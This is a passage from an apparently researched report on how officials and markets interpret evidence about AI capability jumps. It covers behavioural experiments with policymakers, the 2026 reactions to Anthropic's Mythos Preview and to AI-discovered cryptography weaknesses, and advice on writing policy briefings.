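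Participants responded more to good news than to bad news. The odds that someone moved their estimate more than halfway towards the new figure were about twice as high when that figure was better than they had expected. Participants also seemed to pay too little attention to the width of the confidence interval, though this result was weaker and often not statistically significant. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six studies a typical participant would think a programme about 9% more effective than the evidence warranted, and that their range of plausible effects would be 31% too narrow. They found no significant difference in bias between policymakers, practitioners and researchers, but with only about 80 policymakers they could have missed a moderate difference.

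A jump in AI capability is good news to an official who hopes to automate a benefits office and bad news to one who protects hospitals from hackers. If officials share this bias, the first will overrate a high score and the second will underrate it. However, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran a similar experiment with 764 Brazilian municipal officials, most of them mayors, and found little sign that good news influenced them more than bad news.

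Officials do take some account of uncertainty. Vivalt and Coville asked 308 of their participants to divide real money between cash payments, school meals and further research, and carried out one participant's choice. Wide intervals around the results for cash payments reduced that programme's share by 8.4 percentage points, and most of the money went to further research. Funding more research is a reasonable response for school meals, but it can be harmful for AI because the next model may arrive before a new trial is finished, as happened with RAND's.

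Officials may respond more to differences in precision when they see sample sizes instead of confidence intervals. In a follow-up, Vivalt and Coville offered to sell study results of varying precision to 877 online workers. Someone who used the information perfectly would have paid about 40 tokens for the most precise result and 5 for the least precise. Participants offered 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw the equivalent sample sizes. They also offered more for a 99% interval than for the matching 95% one, although both contain the same information. The Brazilian officials also valued large studies more than small ones, and many gave statistical precision as the reason. An official may therefore learn more from "three of ten attempts" than from "30%, with a range of 7% to 65%", though neither study used AI test results.

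### Mayors who acted on research

Changing an official's estimate is of little use unless the official acts on it. Hjort and colleagues are unusual in having measured what governments did afterwards. Their second experiment covered 1,818 Brazilian mayors attending a national convention. About half were randomly invited to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters persuade people to pay their taxes. About 38% of those invited came.

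Between 15 and 24 months later, the researchers asked local officials whether their municipality sent such letters. Among municipalities whose mayors were not invited, 32% did. Attending the session raised the chance that a municipality sent them by 10 percentage points. Since fewer than four in ten invited mayors attended, the invitations raised adoption by only about 4 points.

This is good evidence that leaders will act on research when someone explains it to them, but the conditions were favourable. Reminder letters are cheap and simple, a trusted organisation hosted the session, and a third of municipalities already used the letters. Replacing old software across a hospital system costs far more, and delaying a model's release makes enemies. Hjort and colleagues also concede that a plain recommendation, without evidence, might have worked as well.

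In the first experiment, officials read the result of one study on early childhood programmes, and about a quarter did not change their estimate. This suggests that officials can respond unevenly to a briefing.

### Ten times the impact, twice the money

An official can believe a result and still misjudge how much it matters. Toma and Bell tested this in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2022) with 191 US federal employees from 22 agencies, most of them fairly senior. Each employee read descriptions of hypothetical programmes and gave the highest cost at which they would fund each one. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long their effects lasted, and whether they achieved the final goal or only a step towards it.

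Toma and Bell measured the elasticity of officials' valuations, which is how strongly they respond to a programme's impact. With an elasticity of 1, officials would value a programme with ten times the impact ten times as much. The measured elasticity was 0.33, so ten times the impact raised the valuation only about 2.1 times, and a thousand times the impact raised it about tenfold. Officials responded most to how long effects lasted (0.58) and much less to the number of people reached (0.24). If they judged AI risks in the same way, they would think a weakness that exposed 1,000 hospitals justified only about 1.7 times the budget of one that exposed 100.

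Two simple aids made a large difference. One showed two versions of the same programme side by side. The other, an "impact calculator", converted each possible cost into an annual cost per person helped, using figures the officials already had.

| How officials saw the programme | Elasticity | Value of ten times the impact |
|---|---|---|
| On its own | 0.33 | 2.1 times as much |
| With the impact calculator | 0.53 | 3.4 times as much |
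| Beside another version | 0.59 | 3.9 times as much |

A low elasticity isn't necessarily a mistake, because an official may value launching a programme whatever its size. But neither aid changed what the programmes did, so the improvement suggests that part of the problem was that the judgement was difficult. Officials gave similar reasons when Toma and Bell asked what stops people using evidence. They most often said that people are unsure how to turn it into action and find it hard to work out what it implies.

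In a similar experiment with 500 members of the public, the elasticity was 0.21, so the officials did somewhat better. The aids helped the public too. The World Bank's *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?* reports gains of 0.25 for the side-by-side view and 0.17 for the calculator. Toma and Bell found that giving people both aids roughly doubled the effect.

The aids may help less in a ministry than they did in the survey. Only 13% of the officials invited completed it, and many came through evidence workshops or colleagues responsible for evidence, so they were probably keener on research than most. Officials who saw two versions of a programme that differed in a single feature could also have guessed that their answers were supposed to differ.

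The aids make people more sensitive to whatever numbers they see, including poor ones. If an adviser shows an official Mythos Preview's two results on The Last Ones side by side, the official will respond more strongly to a difference that could be due to chance. A calculator for AI would have a similar weakness, because it would have to start from a guess at how many attacks follow from a test score.

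### Members of parliament and citizens

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared how members of parliament and citizens in Belgium, Canada and Israel made the same decisions. The first round included about 155 politicians and about 1,560 citizens, and the second included about 380 politicians and about 4,400 citizens.

The first task was a famous problem about a disease outbreak that asks people to choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In its classic form, "200 of 600 people will be saved" and "400 of 600 people will die" describe the same certain outcome, but people choose the gamble more often when the options are described in terms of deaths. The results in the table come from the appendix, *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

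| Choice | Politicians | Citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Gambled when the outcomes were gains | 41% | 36% |
| Gambled when the outcomes were losses | 80% | 71% |
| Extended a programme that had lost money | 84% | 71% |
| Kept the plan described as existing policy | 67% | 64% |

In one comparison, rewording a problem shifted politicians' choices by 39 percentage points and citizens' by 35, nearly the same amount. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, found that wording also changed the choices of 440 local politicians in the United States. Holding office therefore seems to offer no protection against the effect of wording. A minister may respond differently to "emergency repairs would protect 200 of our 600 hospitals" than to "emergency repairs would leave 400 of our 600 hospitals exposed".

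The largest difference between the groups is harder to interpret. Participants read that a government had put $500 million into business loans and got back only $300 million or $450 million. The department in charge asked for another $100 million, which it projected would recover both the shortfall and the new money. Sheffer and colleagues treat a vote in favour as throwing good money after bad. But on the department's projection, the extra $100 million would bring back $300 million or $150 million, an excellent return. No group saw the proposal without the earlier loss, so politicians may just have trusted the projection more than citizens did. That would be a different weakness, and it matters when a company assures a government that its safeguards will work.

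Linde and Vis (2016), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, found that Dutch members of parliament departed from the standard theory of rational choice in the same direction as other people, but somewhat less. According to Vis and Stolwijk's account of that study, the politicians were also less prone to exaggerate very small probabilities. *How politicians make decisions under risk* similarly reports that politicians broke the rules of rational choice but seemed more rational than students.

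Both of those studies compared politicians with students, while Sheffer and colleagues used representative samples of citizens. Linde and Vis also used some tasks with real rewards. Either difference could explain the disagreement, which is small because all of these studies found that politicians were swayed by how a choice was presented.

Vis and Stolwijk tested for another error, judging a detailed story to be more likely than a simpler one that includes it. They gave Dutch local politicians and students a description of a woman who sounded like a feminist. Both groups tended to think she was more likely to be a feminist bank employee than a bank employee, which is impossible because every feminist bank employee is a bank employee. The students made the mistake slightly more often. A briefing that describes criminals using a new model to shut down a particular hospital in a heatwave could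 likewise make the event seem more likely to a minister, although each added detail makes it less likely.

### Evidence that contradicts a politician's views

The participants discussed so far had little reason to want a particular answer. In *The Role of Evidence in Politics*, Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues (2019) studied 954 Danish politicians who did. They showed them performance figures for two suppliers of a public service and asked which had done better. Only one answer was correct, but the politicians' existing attitudes affected which one they gave. Aarhus University's *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics* reports the same pattern for schools, road maintenance and rehabilitation after surgery, and largely the same results among voters.

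More evidence strengthened the influence of these attitudes, according to a summary by PoliSciData, a website for teaching political analysis. Baekgaard and colleagues had expected it to reduce that influence.

This seems to conflict with Vivalt and Coville, whose participants moved further towards the evidence when they saw more detailed statistics. But those statistics were for a warm-up question about temperature, in which nobody had a political stake. Extra detail may help people with a neutral question but give them more to argue with on a contested one. A count of failed steps in a cyber test might help a security official, while a legislator who has campaigned against AI regulation could use the same count to dismiss the result.

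When Christensen and Moynihan (2024) required politicians to justify their evaluations, the politicians relied more on their prior attitudes and less on the information, which made errors more likely. They also resisted attempts to correct their bias more than the public did. For anyone preparing a briefing, this is the most troubling difference between politicians and citizens in this research, because politicians spend much of their working lives justifying decisions in public. A minister may find it easier to take in an unwelcome result in private, before having to defend a position on it in parliament.

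### Finance chiefs

Executives can be overconfident even in their own field. *Managerial Recalibrations*, by Boutros, Graham and Harvey, builds on a survey that asked chief financial officers over several years to forecast the return on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and to give a range around each forecast. The ranges were far too narrow on average, so the actual return fell outside them much more often than it should have.

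A finance chief with this habit could narrow a security team's range before it reaches the board. The survey doesn't show that this happens, because it tested how executives forecast markets, not how they read someone else's warning about software. It also doesn't show whether directors would respond better to a break-even probability, such as the bank's 5% threshold.

### Time, staff and elections

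Officials in experiments have better conditions for weighing evidence than they have at work. Vivalt and Coville's participants spent a median of 32 minutes on the survey, with an interviewer beside them. Toma and Bell listed the facts that mattered as separate points, and note that officials may be even less sensitive to impact when making real decisions. Vis and Stolwijk point out that politicians receive far more information each day than other people. A minister with five minutes for a briefing on a new model, between briefings on other subjects, will probably depend more on the briefing's first sentence and on what they already believed. None of these experiments varied the time available, so the size of that effect is unknown.

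Errors can also build up as a briefing passes from staff to a minister. Suppose an adviser has the elasticity Toma and Bell measured and tells the minister only how important a danger seems. A tenfold increase in the danger makes it seem 2.1 times as important to the adviser. If the minister responds to the adviser's judgment with the same elasticity, the danger seems only 1.3 times as important to the minister. The loss is much smaller if the adviser also passes on the original figures.

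Staff can also correct mistakes, so a minister with a good team may do better than the same minister would alone in an experiment. Vivalt and Coville list several methods for reducing such mistakes that had some success in earlier studies, including structured discussion, training in statistics and showing officials the combined result of many studies instead of one.

Elections are the hardest part to reproduce. Most theories predict that elections make politicians favour quick results, but direct evidence has been surprisingly scarce (Sheffer 2023). The studies above provide mixed evidence. Sheffer and colleagues asked politicians and citizens to choose between $10 million for a community centre in six months and a larger sum in two years. On average, politicians required $14.3 million to wait and citizens $14.6 million, so politicians were no less patient. Mentioning an election made no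 significant difference. In Brazil, mayors who could not legally run again were as likely to adopt the tax letters as those who could.

An imagined election puts much less pressure on politicians than a real one, though. Linde and Vis found that Dutch politicians judged gains and losses more by votes than by policy. If ministers do the same after a capability jump, they will see a technically sound response that would lose them votes as a loss. The disease experiment suggests that people who think they are facing a loss are more willing to gamble, so ministers might do nothing and hope that no attack comes.

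## How did officials, banks and markets react to the jumps announced in 2026?

Officials had to respond to two real capability jumps in 2026, whereas none of these experiments involved one. In April Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from the public because of the model's hacking skills. In early December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Both times, the companies knew far more than most of the people who had to respond.

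### Anthropic's announcement in April

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it claimed "a leap" in finding weaknesses in software and working out how to exploit them. It said the model could do both in every major operating system and web browser if a user told it to, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). In one example, Anthropic's security team compromised a browser so that a hacker's website could read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. None of the examples was an attack on a bank itself.

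At first Anthropic gave the model only to a small group of companies, including Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The companies would use it to secure important software before similar models became widely available. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for the work.

These companies received the model on the day of the announcement, so almost all the public evidence that day came from Anthropic. US officials may have known more, because Anthropic had discussed the model's abilities with them before the release.

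### The meeting with the banks

On the same day, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, met the heads of some of America's largest banks at the Treasury. They included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs. Bloomberg revealed the meeting three days later. Its sources said Bessent and Powell wanted to make sure the banks knew about possible future risks from Mythos and similar models, and were taking precautions.

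Officials arranged the meeting at short notice, and Bloomberg's headline makes it sound like an emergency, but many of the executives were already in Washington for a meeting of their advocacy group. Powell's presence may have been a stronger signal than the short notice. The Trump administration was in a court battle with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk, so a warning from the Treasury alone could have looked political. Some of Bloomberg's sources took Powell's involvement to mean that officials were worried about the whole financial system.

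On 10 April Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, told Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the public release "until our officials have figured everything out". This could easily mislead viewers into thinking the government was in control of the danger, because keeping one model from the public does not stop other companies from building similar ones. Bessent and Powell had included that risk in their warning to the banks.

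Other countries reacted within days. The Bank of Canada met the country's major banks on 10 April, and the Bank of England planned a meeting with the heads of banks and insurers. Britain's AISI tested the model and published the results, so UK regulators had evidence from a government body as well as from the company.

Calling the banks together was proportionate to the evidence available in April. A meeting takes a few hours, and a bank that checks its defences benefits even if the new threat arrives later than expected. Officials would have needed much better evidence to justify an expensive measure, such as making banks hold more capital against cyberattacks. Bloomberg reported no move to require this.

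The way officials handled the briefing is easier to criticise. Outsiders couldn't check what the officials told the banks, as with OpenAI's private briefings later in the year. When the news leaked, the public learned that something was urgent but not what anyone should do about it. The officials invited only banks whose failure could threaten the financial system, so smaller banks had to rely on press reports. The banks declined to comment, so it isn't clear whether any of them changed their defences as a result.

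### The practitioners' objections

Some people in computer security, including the cryptographer and writer Bruce Schneier, objected to the reaction. In May, Reuters quoted Isaac Evans, who runs the code-security company Semgrep, on a "communication gap between practitioners and policymakers".

Part of that gap may come from what each group already knew. Practitioners already used AI tools that found real flaws, so they wanted to know how much Mythos Preview added. An official who had not followed those tools may have learned about several years of progress from a single announcement and credited all of it to the new model.

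Sceptics also pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests and that GPT-5.5's launch had not led to a catastrophe. The similar scores were a serious argument, and answering it took new tests. The lack of a catastrophe was weaker evidence, because criminals need time to adopt a new tool, so a few weeks without one would be likely even if the danger were real.

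### Epoch AI's reanalysis

Anthropic's claim involved two skills, both of which an attacker needs, and on 11 June Epoch AI published an analysis that treated them separately. Vulnerability discovery means finding a weakness, such as a line of code that lets an outsider corrupt a computer's memory. Exploit development means turning a known weakness into an attack, for example by finding the exact input that makes a program run the attacker's instructions.

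Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one scale to measure exploit development, and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A bank that had extended the trend would have expected a model this good in about November 2026, but Mythos Preview arrived in April. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

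Mythos Preview's whole interval is above zero, so the model was very probably an above-trend jump in exploit development, but the size of the jump is much less certain. If it was three months, a bank might only need to bring forward its next round of repairs, but if it was 13 months, a plan that looked a year early in March was already late.

Epoch AI also explained why well-informed people had seen no jump. The name "Mythos Preview" covered both an early internal checkpoint and the much stronger version that Glasswing companies received. Some testers had used the early version, which was very close to GPT-5.5, so sceptics who cited their results were right about that version. Many of the first comparisons also relied on benchmarks that were almost saturated, and the difference became clear only with newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

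Faster exploit development can harm a bank even if nobody finds new weaknesses. Suppose a bank takes 30 days to install a fix after the software's maker publishes it, while attackers need 25 days to turn the published weakness into an attack. The bank is exposed for five days. If an AI model cuts the attackers' work to one day, the bank is exposed for 29 days. Epoch AI concluded that if such capabilities became widely available, companies would have to fix weaknesses much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks.

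The evidence on vulnerability discovery looked more dramatic but was harder to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious weaknesses that entered public records for 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, or about 3.6 times the baseline. However, Project Glasswing also paid for a great deal of extra searching, and a similar OpenAI programme, Daybreak, paid for more. If each weakness cost the same to find, spending 3.6 times as much on searching with an unchanged model could produce the whole increase. To tell whether the models had improved, analysts would need to compare them on the same budget.

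Reports from users were mixed too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new kinds of weakness. The security company Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. But when Mythos Preview searched curl, a heavily checked data-transfer program, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that the model was much better at finding weaknesses than earlier tools.

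Curl is an unusually hard test because people and other AI tools had already searched its code, and there may have been little left for even a much better model to find.

Overall, Epoch AI thought earlier models were already very good at finding weaknesses. Mythos Preview's advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which weaknesses were serious, both of which save human time. The officials and the practitioners were each partly right, but about different skills. A minister who heard only of "a leap in cyber skills" could not have known that the evidence was much stronger for one skill than for the other.

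### Attacks in the autumn

Governments and companies continued to issue warnings through the year. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, told boards and executives that "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published an open letter about a "limited window to strengthen cyber defenses". Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) also summarised that window as a matter of months. In the autumn the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in *Cyber chief* of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

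These warnings were not clearly about the same event, and phrases like "months" and "within two years" give no probability. A board that compares them therefore can't tell whether the forecast moved from months to years, and will struggle to judge afterwards whether it was right.

By late November there was also evidence of real attacks. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted hacks since September. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. According to the NCSC, the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but they were not a new kind of attack, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical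 infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

These reports support the general warning the banks received in April, which covered similar models as well as Mythos. They don't show that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic had claimed, because the NCSC described attackers using cheap open models and resold access. They are also poor evidence on whether the restricted release worked. It may have kept a more powerful tool from criminals, or criminals may not have needed one. Nobody knows how many attacks would have succeeded without the warning.

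Ordinary good practice would have stopped most of the attacks that came. Officials couldn't have known this in April, but it suggests that banks did not need an exact measure of the model's skill to decide what to do first.

### Two cryptography findings in one week

Cryptography keeps messages secret and produces digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or approved a payment. Much of the internet relies on two older methods, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, that a powerful enough quantum computer could break. Post-quantum cryptography is designed to resist such computers, and its main new standards are based on mathematical structures called lattices.

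The switch to these standards was already under way. In June 2026 President Trump ordered US agencies to complete it by 2035, with deadlines in 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. AI's ability to help find new attacks was also public knowledge. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how researchers had used Mythos Preview to find attacks that weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, and a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

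Then news of two separate findings came out within three days. On Monday 30 November Anthropic published research by an unreleased model on lattice cryptography, including a theoretical quantum attack. Anthropic said the research did not affect today's security in practice, but had made it less confident in the long-term security of some kinds of lattice. Independent cryptographers agreed that the attack was not practical.

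On Wednesday 2 December, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), said in a joint statement that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries "that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms, and Matishak and Martin reported that it was unclear whether the agencies meant Monday's research.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that on Thursday Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the discovery concerned other algorithms and was "not in the same ballpark". On Saturday Anthropic (2026) confirmed this in a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses "in recent months".

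Doubts about lattices are a reason to be cautious about the new standards, while weaknesses in current algorithms are a reason to adopt those standards sooner. An executive who confused the two findings might wrongly conclude that the old and new systems were both broken and that switching was pointless.

The announcements were also a jump in what outsiders knew, since the findings all became public in one week. The companies said the mathematical weaknesses had always existed but withheld the exact dates on which they found them, so outsiders can't tell whether the models' ability rose suddenly or over many months.

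### What each organisation said

On 2 December the NSA issued a separate advisory to the operators of national security systems, which include classified networks. It warned that the discoveries, together with existing worries about quantum computers, were "a significant threat" (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). The next day NIST (2026), which sets American civilian cryptography standards, published its own statement. The table compares the wording.

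| Organisation and date | Call to act | Reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| NSA advisory, 2 December | "immediately accelerate" the switch | None in the passage that Tsai quotes |
| NSA and two other US agencies, 2 December | upgrade "expeditiously" | no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| NCSC, 2 and 3 December | "urgent action", on the existing timetable | "no immediate threat" |
| NIST, 3 December | "aggressively accelerate" planned switches | "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards |
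| Anthropic and OpenAI, 5 December | move their own systems by the first half of 2027 | no "immediate threat to the public" |

The reassurances differed in scope. The US agencies denied an "immediate and widespread" threat, which left open an immediate but narrow one, such as a foreign intelligence service attacking a few valuable targets. Anthropic and OpenAI's reassurances covered only the public. Whitehouse went furthest, saying there was no immediate threat at all and that people "should not worry about their bank account security". But he added that the threat would remain "the domain of national security", so his statement offered less reassurance to defence ministers than to bank customers.

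Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST said it was confident after assessing the research that Anthropic had reported, apparently Monday's lattice papers. NIST did not address the secret findings. Someone who read only the word "confident" could think NIST had declared today's encryption safe, although NIST was asking organisations to replace it faster.

The US agencies also called AI "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's official name for all AI. A foreign official who didn't know this could take the statements to mean that AI had surpassed human intelligence.

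### How both messages can be true

"Accelerate immediately" and "no immediate threat" are compatible because changing cryptography takes years and some secrets must last even longer. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to decrypt later. Suppose an organisation will finish changing its cryptography in *M* years, its messages must stay secret for *S* years, and attackers will be able to break the current method in *A* years. The last message sent before the change must stay secret until year *M* + *S*. If *M* + *S* is greater than *A*, attackers will be able to read some messages while they still matter.

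For example, a health service might need four years to switch and have records that must stay private for ten years, while an attack will become possible in eight. Nobody can read its messages today, but attackers who record them until the switch is finished will be able to read all four years' messages while they are still meant to be private. If the health service finishes in one year, it exposes only one year's messages. Each month of delay exposes another month of messages.

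Digital signatures are different, because attackers can't forge one until they have a working attack. An organisation that replaces its signatures by year *A* is safe. Equipment that nobody can update is an exception, and the NSA warned that buying it now could mean expensive replacements later.

Outsiders did not know whether the secret discoveries had shortened *A* by months, by decades or, for most algorithms, not at all. Still, a faster switch helps in every case because it also protects against quantum computers.

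The US and UK deadlines differed less than their tones did. The US order had set dates of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems, and the NCSC wanted the highest-priority ones finished by the end of 2030. The NCSC kept that date after the discovery, but Whitehouse said it was not optional, although some organisations had treated it that way. Some of the American urgency may have been due to timing. The NSA's advisory came a month before an existing 1 January deadline for national security systems, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

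### What people inferred from the silence

Because officials named no algorithms, specialists tried to work out which ones were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, studied which algorithms the NSA had told operators to remove. He concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought, and that RSA might still serve as a stopgap. Tsai also quotes Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected.

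Valsorda's inference was reasonable but far from certain. Matishak and Martin note that the NSA did not describe the listed algorithms as broken, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems. The NSA could have listed them only because they lacked that approval.

Schneier then wrote that a reliable source had told him one widely used curve, P-256, was "broken", but he cautioned that cryptographers use that word differently from most people. They may call a method broken if an attack is faster than it should be, even if nobody could carry it out, so a minister who hears the word can't tell whether the attack is practical. Breaking P-256 should take about 2¹²⁸ steps, or about 11 trillion years on a computer that does a billion billion steps a second. A cryptographer could call the curve broken if an attack took 2¹⁰⁰ steps, though the same computer would still need about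 40,000 years. An attack that took 2⁷⁰ steps would need about 20 minutes.

News reports made the message stronger in places. The US agencies had referred to "some cryptography currently in use". *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) described AI as getting closer to cracking the encryption "that underpins all of modern life", although the article as a whole was reassuring. Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026) attributed the phrase "a significant threat" to the AI companies, when it was the NSA's judgement.

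Others tried to calm people down. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said readers were making too much of the advisories, which he saw as setting a strategic priority instead of declaring an emergency. By Saturday a US official was telling reporters that "The world is not ending", a quote that Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) used as their title. They describe the companies' joint statement that day as an effort to avoid repeating a "chaotic rollout" that had left even cybersecurity experts unsure how serious the threat was.

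### The fall in Bitcoin's price

Bitcoin fell by a reported 8% to 14% on Thursday 3 December, the day after the NSA's warning. The figures vary mostly because they were measured at different times of day. By early Saturday the price was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November.

Several facts suggest that the warning caused much of Thursday's fall. Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) reported that shares were flat and gold rose that day, so investors were not simply selling all risky assets. James Butterfill, head of research at the investment firm CoinShares, attributed the selling "in significant part" to fears about cryptography, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). Shares in cybersecurity companies also rose strongly that week.

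But the warning can't explain the whole fall since early November. Bitcoin was worth about $82,000 on 4 November and, by Causa Markets' figures, was already down to about $59,000 before Thursday's fall, so more than half of the month's loss had happened by then. Some of the earlier selling may have been due to rumours about AI and encryption in late November, but The Korea Times' *Bitcoin tumbles nearly 14% as encryption alert dents sentiment* (2026) notes that markets were also watching interest rates and other risks.

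Borrowing probably made the fall worse. An investor who puts in $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 of Bitcoin loses the whole $1,000 if the price falls 10%. The lender then sells the Bitcoin to get its money back, which pushes the price down further. Forced sales like this totaled more than $2 billion in one day across all cryptocurrencies.

A price fall is a poor measure of how dangerous investors think a discovery is. If Bitcoin would become worthless after a successful attack and otherwise keep its value, a 12% fall would mean that investors had raised their estimate of the chance of such an attack by about 12 percentage points. But forced sales and other news can cause the same fall even if that estimate rises much less.

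It isn't clear that investors over-reacted. Bitcoin depends on digital signatures, and the NSA's list included some algorithms that cryptocurrencies use. Bitcoin also has no central authority that can order an upgrade. The bank Standard Chartered gave this as a reason upgrading could be slow when it halved its 2027 forecast for Bitcoin's price to $100,000. An ordinary bank can change its own software and often reverse a fraudulent payment, so it made sense for investors to worry more about Bitcoin than about banks. But they were selling without knowing which algorithms were weak or how practical any attack was, and Standard Chartered's reduced forecast was still more than twice Saturday's price.

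### Was the secrecy justified?

Soghoian, a privacy and cybersecurity researcher, blames the panic on the lack of solid information. He worries that frightened organisations will rush the switch to new algorithms, which costs more than a planned switch and can take important systems offline. NIST had asked for "both urgency and care", with high-risk systems first, but gave no details to help organisations decide which of their current algorithms to replace first.

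Anthropic and OpenAI had good reason to withhold their methods, which could have helped attackers. They had a weaker but still reasonable case for withholding the algorithms' names, because a name would have shown attackers where to look, and just knowing that an attack exists makes it easier to find. But Valsorda and Schneier publicly pointed to 256-bit curves within days. If they were right, the secrecy delayed attackers only briefly while leaving most officials and executives to rely on rumours. Some organisations may replace the wrong systems first if the two were wrong.

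On the public evidence, speeding up a switch that governments had already ordered was proportionate, but replacing every system at once would have been an over-reaction. Only people who have seen the classified details can judge whether the agencies were right that there was no immediate threat. The companies took the findings seriously enough to bring forward a switch that had been several years away. But AI companies are unusually attractive targets and have many skilled engineers, so a hospital or town council should check what it can safely do before copying their timetable.

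Officials may hear of the next discovery before the public does. According to Soghoian, Reuters reported on 6 December that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at findings for the NSA. The day before, Anthropic and OpenAI had argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time, and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If the rules take effect, ministers with access to the NSA's briefings may have more time to prepare, but fewer outside experts will be able to tell them whether a briefing is accurate.

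## What should a briefing on a capability jump contain?

A briefing has to tell a busy reader what a test found, how far to trust the result and what the reader could do about it. AI evaluators, intelligence agencies and researchers who study how organisations use evidence have written advice on this. The three main guides below are based on experience and argument, and none includes an experiment testing its advice.

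### Starting from a decision

In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, a talk at a Washington event, Wei (2025) assumed that a policymaker might have a minute for a one-page summary. Wei, who works at RAND, was presenting slides by a colleague, Ella Guest. The advice to evaluators was to connect a score to a specific account of how harm would happen, to a risk threshold, and to something a government can do, such as tightening export controls.

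Wei also ranks types of test by realism, and the more realistic ones take more time, money and expertise. Multiple-choice questions are the least realistic, followed by open-ended questions, long tasks that a model works through alone, and trials that measure how much AI helps people. A briefing can say in a few words which type of test produced the result, because "the model answered questions about hacking" and "the model hacked a test network" should lead to different decisions.

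Wei is also concerned about the "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. If eight releases in a row each raise a success rate by five percentage points, the total rise is 40 points, but no single briefing would show a jump. A writer can avoid missing the total rise by comparing each result with the one from a fixed earlier date as well as with the previous model's.

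Wei's first piece of advice is that evaluators should choose capabilities that would prompt policymakers to act, even if others are more worrying in isolation. This makes a result more likely to be used, but it is riskier because evaluators who follow the advice too closely could neglect a danger that no department feels responsible for.

### Keeping evidence apart from judgement

American intelligence analysts have binding rules for this kind of writing. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's directive *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as ICD 203, requires them to put the main message first, describe how good their sources are, consider other explanations, say whether their judgement has changed, and name developments that would change it.

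A briefing must also separate information from assumptions and judgements. "The model completed the attack in 8 of 20 attempts" is information. "Criminals will have a similar model within nine months" is a judgement, and it may rest on an assumption that models will spread as quickly as before. A minister who doubts that assumption can then reject the forecast and still accept the test result.

The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence, which is how well supported the likelihood estimate is. Two analysts might each give a 25% chance of an attack, one based on hundreds of past cases and the other on three colleagues' guesses. New evidence could easily change the second estimate. The directive bars analysts from stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers mix them up.

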